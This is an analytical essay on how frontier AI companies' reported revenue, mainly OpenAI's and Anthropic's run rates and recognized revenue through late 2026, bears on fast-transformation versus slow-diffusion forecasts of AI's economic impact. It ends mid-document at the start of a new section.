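# Frontier AI company revenue as evidence between fast-transformation and slow-diffusion forecasts

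## How AI company revenue is counted, and where it stands in December 2026

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose models close to the limit of what anyone can currently build and sells access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest companies that do little else. Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms also train strong models, but they either do so within much larger businesses or have much lower sales.

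Some forecasters expect fast transformation, in which AI does most cognitive work and remakes the economy within a few years. Others expect slow diffusion, in which AI's economic effects spread over decades, at the pace organizations change. Revenue is relevant to this disagreement because it shows that customers think the models are worth the price, which benchmark scores don't measure. That price may be below the cost of providing the service.

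*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts sales of generative AI at roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If revenue at the leading companies kept tripling every year, which is about tenfold every two years, it would match the present world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They conclude that either growth slows within those six years or AI will have reshaped the economy by the end of them. The timing of a slowdown therefore matters a lot to the dispute between the fast and slow forecasts. Detecting one requires figures that mean the same thing from one quarter to the next, and the published figures only roughly meet that standard.

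### What the figures measure

Most headline revenue figures are run rates. A run rate, or annualized revenue, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar extrapolation. If a company takes in $2 billion in October, its run rate at the end of October is $24 billion, even if it has earned only $10 billion since January. Companies choose their own method, and the base period can be a quarter, a month or a single day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

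Anthropic disclosed how it calculates run-rate revenue when it registered to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company annualizes what customers paid for usage over the latest 28 days and what subscribers paid over one month. Anthropic cautions that the number is based on internal data that no outsider has verified, and that it is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes OpenAI's figure as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of the year's usage from recent data, which would make the method broadly similar to Anthropic's.

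The usage part deserves some suspicion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, puts it at 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Usage charges vary with customers' activity each month, and annualizing a 28-day window multiplies its revenue by about thirteen, so one busy period can add billions to the total.

Recognized revenue is the revenue a company books for a completed period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 on October 1 for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $100 a month, or $300 by the end of December. Companies can report this figure only after the period ends, and private companies need not publish it at all. It is more reliable, though, because a company is legally responsible for the revenue it reports in a securities filing. Anthropic published its recognized revenue in stages, adding the third quarter in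 its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an update to the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares.

Anthropic's run rates can be checked against its recognized revenue, because a quarter's revenue times four should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter. Anthropic recognized $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is $46 billion a year, and Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, put its run rate above $47 billion in May. The third quarter's $16.96 billion comes to $68 billion a year. That falls between the $65 billion run rate of late July, which Bloomberg reported and Axios relayed in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and about $71 billion at the end of September. The September figure follows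 from TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which notes that Anthropic gave its October run rate as $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month before. Anthropic's run rates therefore look accurate as descriptions of a moment, but at the end of September the run rate was about twice the company's revenue over the previous twelve months, which was about $35 billion.

Gross and net booking differ in how they treat sales through cloud resellers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. An AI company that books gross records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while one that books net records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way.

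Anthropic books these sales gross, while OpenAI books certain partner sales net, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, and that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) confirmed the gross treatment from Anthropic's prospectus. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower the company's figure by about 6–10%. That would reduce $81 billion to $73–76 billion, still far above OpenAI's figure.

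### From quarterly growth to a yearly multiple

Companies and newspapers quote growth by the quarter, while the forecasts mostly use growth multiples, meaning revenue at the end of a year divided by revenue at its start. If revenue grows by a fraction *g* every quarter, the growth multiple for the year is (1 + *g*)⁴. Multiplying the quarterly percentage by four is wrong because each quarter's growth builds on the last.

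Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the amended filing. The conversions are:

- 144% a quarter: 2.44⁴ ≈ 35x a year
- 47% a quarter: 1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7x a year

Both numbers show how much revenue would grow in a year if the quarter's growth rate held for three more quarters, which rarely happens. Anthropic's revenue never grew 35x in a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times the $1.4 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2025.

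The drop in annualized growth from 35x to 4.7x looks milder over a longer run of quarters. Anthropic took in $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third. Subtracting its first nine months from its full-year total of $4.585 billion leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth. From the third quarter of 2025 through the third quarter of 2026, quarterly growth was roughly 78%, 46%, 132%, 144% and 47%. The latest rate matches that of late 2025, on a base about eight times as large, and the first half of 2026 stands out.

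The dollar increases fit an exponential less well. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $2.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.8 billion in the second and $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the third quarter was the first to add fewer dollars than the one before, whereas under steady exponential growth each quarter adds more. Price cuts and contract discounts explain some of the drop. Anthropic told investors they reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but adding that back still leaves the increase below the second quarter's.

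### The record from 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, which included the first month of ChatGPT. It reached a run rate of $1 billion during 2023. For later years, You and Bye track OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic started far behind and overtook OpenAI, partly by winning business that OpenAI might have had. The combined total has an advantage over either company's own figure because customers who move between the two mostly cancel out.

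The separate figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) for 2025, the investment firm InterCapital for Anthropic's early run rates, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports*, for OpenAI through autumn 2026. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Combined run rate | Anthropic recognized revenue | Sources |
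|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2023 | 1 | – | – | – | You and Bye |
| Start of 2024 | about 2* | 0.09 | 2.1 | – | You and Bye; InterCapital |
| Start of 2025 | 5 | 1 | 6.5 | – | You and Bye; Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | 13 | 5 | about 18 | – | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2026 | about 21* | 9 | 30 | 4.59 (all of 2025) | You and Bye; Sacra |
| End of March 2026 | about 25* | 30 | about 55 | 4.73 (January–March) | You and Bye; InterCapital; Sacra |
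| May 2026 | – | 47 | – | 11.56 (April–June) | Lipschultz and Metz; Sacra |
| August 2026 | over 40 | 65 | 105 | – | You and Bye |
| End of September 2026 | about 50 | about 71 | about 121 | 16.96 (July–September) | Dina; TMTPost; Sacra |
| End of October 2026 | – | 81 | – | – | EconoTimes |
| End of November 2026 | about 50 | – | about 130† | – | Forlini |

\* The combined total minus Anthropic's figure.
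† With Anthropic's figure for the end of October.

The rows do not add up exactly. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's $5 billion and Anthropic's $1 billion sum to $6 billion, while the combined figure is $6.5 billion. A gap of about that size is to be expected from leaked and rounded numbers.

You and Bye report that combined revenue grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. Between January and August 2026 it grew 3.5x, an annualized pace of 7.5x. They noticed signs of slowing during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. They warn, however, that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take this slowdown literally.

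### The other developers

Far less is public about other companies. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. Without that step, money a customer pays to a software company would be counted again when that company pays Anthropic for the model inside its product. By August the estimate was approaching $200 billion, so OpenAI and Anthropic together held somewhat more than half. Every other company whose main business is developing models, including xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers, had a run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026.

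Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its revenue because Google sells AI mostly as part of other products. Sacra notes that it can build its Gemini models into Search, its Workspace office software, Android and the Chrome browser. Outsiders can't tell how much Gemini adds to the price of a search ad. Google Cloud also resells Claude, so some of what customers spend on AI through Google is revenue for Anthropic, and adding Google's cloud sales to Anthropic's would count it twice. Meta's AI revenue is even harder to separate, since Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and better models would mostly show up as better-targeted ads. xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, so its sales are included in a larger firm's accounts.

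The Chinese developers' revenue understates how much people use their models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sacra describes American hosting companies selling access to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the coding tool Cursor building its own model on an earlier Kimi. In such cases, much of what customers pay goes to the host or the toolmaker. If use shifted heavily toward open models, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic could grow more slowly while AI spread just as fast. That shift may already have begun, since Lipschultz and Metz report that DeepSeek has been gaining market share. They also report that it is preparing to sell shares, which would make its accounts public.

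### OpenAI's September figure and its flat autumn

Press reports gave conflicting figures for OpenAI's September 2026 run rate, as Dina's timeline shows. In mid-August, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. On September 29, Axios reported a figure nearing $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that the run rate had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September, and The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors the same.

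Accounts conflict on where the $70 billion figure came from. The Financial Times traced it to OpenAI investors who were trying to make the company's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which would mean counting partner sales gross. On that account, the $20 billion gap is mostly the difference between gross and net booking. A person who spoke to The Information blamed a single investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. But Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure to investors, and The Irish Times also attributed it to the company in its headline, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

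A mistake could have come from applying Friar's 70% growth figure to the wrong base. Growth of 70% from $41 billion, which is close to the August figure reported in newspapers, gives $70 billion. To reach $50 billion, the same growth has to start from about $29 billion.

OpenAI's recognized revenue can help decide between the $50 billion and $70 billion run rates. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second. A run rate that climbed steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over three months would bring in about $9.7 billion, while one that climbed from $41 billion to $70 billion would bring in about $13.6 billion. The $50 billion figure therefore fits OpenAI's recognized revenue, and the $70 billion figure could be right only as a gross count of sales that OpenAI does not book in full.

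OpenAI's August figure included revenue the company no longer received, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. That revenue had come from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to Azure cloud customers, and it ended around April, when the two companies revised their agreement. The rise from "over $40 billion" in August to $50 billion in September therefore probably understates OpenAI's growth over those weeks, because the August figure was too high.

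OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as at the end of September. Several outlets published this figure, but all of them took it from one Wall Street Journal article. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) dates that article to December 3. The Journal relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said the figure was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, which implies a forecast of about $62 billion. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had told prospective investors in October to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Reaching that would take 40% growth in December.

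The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model and said that neither consumers nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected. OpenAI responded that it was still in the early stages of realizing the technology's economic potential, and pointed to its advertising business, whose run rate has reached $3 billion. It told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. None of this contradicts a flat October and November. A single anonymously sourced article is still weak evidence for such an important number, although its September starting point matches what OpenAI had told investors.

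### The combined pace since August

Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion make a combined run rate of about $130 billion, up from $105 billion in August. The total grew about 24% in three months, which is about 2.4x a year (1.24⁴). This is a slower rate than in any period in the table, including 2024, when the total grew 3.1x.

Anthropic's figures run from the end of July to the end of October and OpenAI's from mid-August to the end of November, so the combined period is approximate. Treating it as four months lowers the pace to 1.9x. But the total leaves out whatever Anthropic gained in November. If it gained another $10 billion, as it did in October, the total would be about $140 billion and the pace over four months about 2.4x.

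Growth rates calculated over very short windows are even less reliable. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion over August and September, an annual pace of 1.7x, and then to $81 billion in October, an annual pace of 4.9x. Neither pace should be read as a change in the market. Anthropic warned of slower growth in the same filing that disclosed October's jump (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

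Mixing gross and net figures adds a different kind of error, which matters mainly when customers switch channels. Taking 6–10% off Anthropic's run rate at both ends lowers the total by $4–8 billion but leaves the 2.4x growth multiple almost unchanged. If a business moves $100 a month of spending from an OpenAI model on Azure, where OpenAI no longer receives a share, to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and OpenAI loses nothing. The combined annual run rate rises by $1,200, although the business spends the same amount. Neither company has published how much spending has moved this way since August, but to the extent that it has, 2.4x overstates the growth in customer spending.

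## The fast-transformation view and the revenue it implies through 2028

People who expect fast transformation think the combined run rate of about $130 billion is small compared with what AI companies will earn by 2030. So far customers have mostly bought tools that help people work, but on this view they will soon buy AI that does the work itself.

Anthropic officially made such a forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can do whatever a person can do at a computer. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, the AI safety organization Redwood Research concluded that such systems could run AI research with almost no human help and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people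 can do remotely. There would probably be enough copies to do more than a quarter of that work in the United States at once. Redwood Research gave such AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, although it thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

### Why capable AI should earn revenue on the scale of wages

An employer who pays an analyst $60,000 a year would gain by buying AI that does the job equally well at any price below $60,000, less the cost of switching. The potential market for such AI is the wage bill for the work it can do, which is far larger than what firms spend on software. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year in his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

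If 40% of those wages pay for work people do at a computer, AI takes over a quarter of that work, and AI companies charge a fifth of the wage for it, they would earn roughly $1 trillion a year, almost eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. All three percentages are guesses, and halving any one halves the revenue.

Patel rejected the usual objection that organizations change slowly, however good the technology. Firms already hire new workers all the time, he argued, and adopting AI should be easier. A new employee needs months to learn the job and may turn out to be a bad hire. AI can read all of a company's files in minutes, and once one copy works well, the firm can use more copies of the same model. If established firms still refused to use it, Patel argued, AI as capable as human geniuses could start its own companies.

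Competition is a harder problem for the wage argument, because it could push the price of AI labor down toward the cost of running it. Most of the benefit would then go to customers, and revenue could stay well below the scale of wages even if AI transformed the economy. Amodei expects prices to stay above cost because models differ noticeably and the high cost of entry will leave only three or four developers, as in cloud computing. But Amodei acknowledged that this might not hold if AI became good enough to build competing models itself.

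### The AI 2027 path

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain, which earns about $45 billion in 2026, a figure Anthropic will probably pass this year. OpenBrain reaches a revenue run rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2027 and earns $140 billion over that year, 3.1 times its 2026 revenue. *AI 2027* bases this growth rate on very little data, chiefly OpenAI's rise from $1 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024. Defenders of the scenario argued that subscription businesses already earn around $100 billion, so AI as capable as OpenBrain's could plausibly earn that much regardless of the earlier trend.

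FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the scenario, asked where $100 billion could come from. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* started from OpenAI's run rate in early 2025 and divided it by type of product, in billions of dollars:

| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8x |
| Tools that assist office workers | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6x |
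| Agents | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125x |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3x |

Agents here are systems that do whole jobs, or large parts of them, with little supervision. FutureSearch lists five kinds: personal assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers such as analysts, software engineers, and researchers. It expects companies to charge a sizable fraction of a worker's salary for them, so two thirds of the total depends on the wage argument. Its text gives the total as $99 billion, which is $4.5 billion more than the table shows. The difference may be sales of direct access to the models, which the table omits.

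The exercise shows what the scenario requires, but it is weak evidence that the scenario will happen, because FutureSearch took the $100 billion as given and looked for a way to reach it. FutureSearch published its forecast of OpenAI's 2027 revenue separately. The scenario's overall growth of 14.3x in just under two and a half years is about 3x a year, which is slower than Anthropic has grown. The 125x growth in revenue from agents would be harder to achieve.

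That suggests looking at what customers buy as well as how much they spend, but company accounts make this difficult. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage charges, and a firm pays the same kind of charge whether Claude answers an employee's questions or replaces the employee.

### Larsen's extrapolation

In early 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an argument that goes from revenue to a date for AGI:

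1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about 10x a year for three years and reached about $10 billion at the end of 2025. It may keep growing at that rate.
2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. Growth of 10x a year takes Anthropic to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. AGI therefore arrives between those dates.

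Larsen defined AGI as the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the human researchers. That is probably easier to reach than matching skilled people at virtually all cognitive work. Larsen set the lower limit at $100 billion because anything less would have meant AGI during 2026, which seemed unlikely. The upper limit was $10 trillion because one company's revenue would then equal about a tenth of world output, and the whole AI industry might account for half or more. Larsen thought AGI would surely exist by that point.

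Larsen was fairly comfortable with the revenue range and doubted that the growth would last. The record supports the tenfold rate as a description of the past. 李, in *Anthropic IPO估值有多激进？*, relays Anthropic's statement that its run rate grew more than tenfold in each of the three years to early 2026. Since then it has gone from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, so 2026 as a whole will come close to 10x. But the date for $10 trillion depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from $81 billion at the end of October 2026:

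- at 10x a year, Anthropic reaches $10 trillion around the end of 2028
- at 3x a year, it gets there in early 2031
- at 2.4x a year, the recent pace of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, it gets there in spring 2032

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubted from the start that tenfold growth would continue, because Anthropic's computing power was only going to triple. He later said he was surprised when Anthropic's run rate tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

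The lower limit also looks too low. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, so a company can reach $100 billion without an extraordinary product. A defender replied that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, whereas AI revenue comes from new spending. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that $100 billion of new spending requires AGI. Raising the limit to $1 trillion, as one critic suggested, moves the earliest date from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027.

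### The circularity objection

Critics also said that the argument was circular, because if a company can earn $10 trillion only after it has built AGI, anyone who predicts $10 trillion by 2028 is already predicting AGI by 2028. One critic compared it to arguing that half the world will drive for Uber because Uber's revenue is growing at a rate that would eventually require it.

The chance of $10 trillion by the end of 2028 cannot be higher than the chance of AGI by then. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 5% chance must therefore give $10 trillion at most a 5% chance. Telling this person that the trend line leads to $10 trillion adds nothing, because they already expect growth to fall below the trend.

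Larsen replied that the comparison with ordinary companies fails. There are good reasons to expect a taxi service to stop growing long before it employs half the world. There is no comparable reason to expect AI to stop early, because it could in principle do everything people do, so critics have to explain why its growth will slow. Another defender thought the only problem was the word AGI. Without it, the argument is a claim about a measured trend, that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if revenue keeps growing at its present rate.

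I think the objection holds for the projected $10 trillion but not for revenue already earned. Both sides can see that Anthropic reached $81 billion, whatever they believe about AGI. If people who expect AGI soon would have predicted that figure with more confidence than people who don't, it supports their view.

Defenders and critics also disagreed about whether a company would need AGI to earn $10 trillion. Defenders argued that a company earning that much must be selling to nearly every industry, which it couldn't do if its AI lacked any major skill. Critics answered that the world probably already spends around $10 trillion on engineers, doctors, lawyers and similar experts. They argued that AI only a little better than today's could win much of that money in a decade without being able to write well, do manual work or improve itself.

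A defender accepted this and narrowed the claim. Revenue of $10 trillion would be strong evidence of AGI only if it came by about 2029, because firms could not build the products and reorganize whole industries around today's kind of AI that quickly. By 2036, ordinary adoption could produce the same revenue.

### Whether long timelines require a sharp slowdown

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, makes a more modest argument from the same revenue record. Sceptics used to dismiss forecasts of powerful AI as speculation, with some justification. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, for example, compared the computing used to train AI with the computing done by human brains. It reached a median date of about 2052, but that date moved by decades depending on how one made the comparison. An argument from revenue needs fewer assumptions. People are paying more and more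 for AI, and very long timelines would require that growth to slow dramatically. Schubert thinks the burden of proof is now on anyone who predicts such a slowdown.

Schubert also rejects the idea that the revenue is only hype, because people who use AI every day are less likely to misjudge whether it helps them than investors are to misjudge what a company will be worth in ten years.

For the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to stay below $10 trillion for the next ten years, growth would have to average less than about 1.5x a year. Growth is now 2.4x a year, so Schubert is right that long timelines require a slowdown. But few companies of this size have ever grown 1.5x a year for a decade, so such a slowdown would be normal. I think the revenue record therefore shifts less of the burden of proof than Schubert claims.

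Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, objected to extending a trend without explaining what causes it, noting that a car that accelerates for ten seconds will not go on to exceed the speed of light. AI revenue so far also fits with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that is useful but never becomes general. Another commenter argued that revenue does not prove transformative AI is near, but that language models are now certain to become a bigger business than the internet or smartphones, whose leading companies earn about $1 trillion a year between them. This is still a prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow about eightfold to match that figure.

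### What Dario Amodei expects

Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, and had added a few billion more in January. He called this growth bizarre, said it could not go on forever, and guessed it would slow somewhat during 2026. In an interview published in Chinese in June (虎嗅网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代*, 2026), he said that growth had far exceeded expectations and that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter. The run rate did more than triple, but recognized revenue grew about 2.3x.

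Amodei describes two exponentials. Models improve quickly, and adoption follows after a delay, quickly but "not infinitely fast". For example, an individual developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, at once. A large company has to get it past its lawyers and security staff, justify the cost to managers, and then roll it out to perhaps 3,000 developers. Amodei says large companies have adopted Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but months later than startups.

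Amodei applies the same reasoning to powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Even with such AI, a company already earning hundreds of billions could grow its revenue by no more than perhaps 3–5x a year, or 10x. He gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three.

Amodei was least certain about revenue. He thought trillions of dollars could start arriving one or two years after the technology, or perhaps as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. Even so, he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he thought plausible, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions when the geniuses arrive in 2028, and adoption takes two more years to bring it to trillions.

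### Projections for 2027 and 2028

Bankers and investors have been using much smaller forecasts. Reuters reported in August, citing sources, that Anthropic expected revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028 and that its IPO valuation depended on this forecast (Wang, 2026). Reaching that level by mid-2028 from the October run rate of $81 billion would take growth of only about 1.7x a year.

Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading Anthropic's share sale, has since been more optimistic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) lists the figures the bank gave a prospective investor: $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the 2030 estimate as about $685 billion. The list has no figure for 2028, but a constant growth rate from 2027 to 2029 would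 put that year's revenue near $245 billion.

The table compares these projections with the forecasts from the fast-transformation view, in billions of dollars.

| Forecast | What it measures | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, annual revenue | 45 | 140 | – | – |
| Larsen's extrapolation | Anthropic, run rate at year-end | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | – |
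| Amodei's slowest plausible case | AI industry | – | – | low hundreds | trillions by 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | Anthropic, annual revenue | 52 | 136 | about 245 (interpolated) | 442 in 2029, 685 in 2030 |
| Anthropic's internal forecast | Anthropic, annual revenue | – | – | 190–200 | – |
| Reported OpenAI projection | Unclear | – | 105 | – | – |

Goldman's estimate for 2026 already looks a little low. Anthropic booked about $33.3 billion in the first nine months, so it would need $18.7 billion in the fourth quarter to match the estimate. If its run rate stayed at the October level through December, it would bring in about $20 billion that quarter.

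The 2027 estimate implies that annual revenue will grow 2.6x, but much of that growth has already happened, since Anthropic is ending 2026 with a run rate far above its revenue for the year. If the run rate is about $90 billion in December, it has to grow only about 2.2x during 2027, to around $195 billion, to produce the estimated $136 billion in revenue. Anthropic's own forecast of $190–200 billion for 2028 would then mean no growth during 2028, so either Anthropic was being cautious or the forecast is out of date.

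Goldman earns fees from the share sale, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Stanciuc notes that the research firm New Constructs values Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, while the shares were offered at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Goldman itself does not expect Anthropic to generate cash until 2030, when spending on computing would be nearly $400 billion a year.

The OpenAI figure is harder to use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) describes it as unverified and says it could mean either revenue booked in 2027 or a run rate. If it is a run rate at the end of 2027, $105 billion is 2.1x the current $50 billion. If it is revenue booked over the year, the run rate would have to grow about 3.8x, to roughly $190 billion, which is a lot to expect after a flat October and November. The same projections show OpenAI using $40 billion of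 cash in 2027, after $45 billion in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes those cash figures to people familiar with the company's finances.

### Why the projections are lower than the statements imply

Anthropic's plan for $200 billion in 2028 seems modest if its chief executive, Amodei, expects a country of geniuses within a few years. Patel raised a version of this point with him, asking why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power.

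Amodei answered that a company has to order computing power a year or two before it can use it. At 10x a year, Anthropic would have $1 trillion in revenue at the end of 2027, and serving that demand would require committing to about $1 trillion of computing a year for several years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, or if growth were 5x, Anthropic would go bankrupt. It therefore buys enough for strong growth and accepts that it could not serve all the demand if revenue grew tenfold. Fortune (2026) contrasted this caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest cloud companies commit each year.

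A company that believed in fast transformation might still plan modestly, because overspending could ruin it. Suppose it thought 2028 revenue was equally likely to be $200 billion or $1 trillion. The average is $600 billion, but spending on that basis would ruin the company if revenue turned out to be $200 billion. It would therefore plan for close to $200 billion, and investors would see a figure much like Anthropic's.

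Patel was not fully persuaded, and suggested that someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away could take the same position as Amodei. Amodei rejected that. I think Patel had a point, since we can't tell from Anthropic's spending alone which of these beliefs it holds. Goldman's analysts, who don't face the same risk of bankruptcy, forecast that growth will slow to 1.8x a year between 2027 and 2029, when Amodei expects powerful AI to speed it up. They seem to be forecasting a very successful software company. Even if it reached their $685 billion for 2030, two more companies would have to match it for the industry to reach $2 trillion.

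The industry as a whole is building for more than that. Amodei estimated that it would add 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and about three times as much each year after, or roughly 100 gigawatts in 2028. He put the cost at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, so the 2028 additions would cost $1–1.5 trillion a year. In his simplified example of a profitable AI company, $100 billion of computing supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, AI companies would need $1.5–2.3 trillion of annual revenue from the 2028 additions alone.

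Amodei's statements and the projections conflict mostly over the years after 2028. In Amodei's slowest plausible case, the industry earns low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028, and the projections for Anthropic and OpenAI together exceed that. Anthropic could meet its 2028 forecast exactly without showing that Amodei was wrong.

### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project now expects powerful AI sooner than it did in the summer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. By this term they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar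 work will exist before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speedup. From this, the team calculates that AI is accelerating progress by 1.7x, a level reached about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Simple extrapolations from the new data put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3x to 3x, so the forecast depends on an uncertain estimate.

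The forecast's summary gives no revenue figures, but the forecast implies some. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing at 2.4x a year until the end of 2027, their combined run rate would reach about $330 billion. If AI able to do all white-collar work arrives then, and revenue grows at the 3–5x or 10x a year that Amodei says such a product could achieve, the run rate would be between $1 trillion and $3.3 trillion at the end of 2028. Without that breakthrough, continued 2.4x growth would bring it to about $800 billion. The slow end of the fast forecast is therefore hard to distinguish from growth at the current pace, and only a run rate well above $1 trillion would clearly favor the fast-transformation view by then.

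A superhuman AI researcher might not raise revenue in its first year. A company could use it internally and give it computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Companies may also hold back models they consider dangerous. In the June interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the public release of its Mythos model, which could carry out a complete cyberattack on its own, and that the delay had cost the company sales.

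## The slow-diffusion view and the revenue it implies through 2028

Many people who expect slow diffusion accept that models will keep improving quickly, but doubt that hospitals, law firms and factories will change how they work as fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

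In a guide to the essay that September, they complained that some readers had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. They wrote that those readers had misunderstood it, because the slow timeline never assumed that models would stop improving. They also don't think a breakthrough should count against their view. Benchmark scores are therefore nearly useless for testing it, which leaves evidence about who uses AI and what they pay for it.

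### From a new model to a changed workplace

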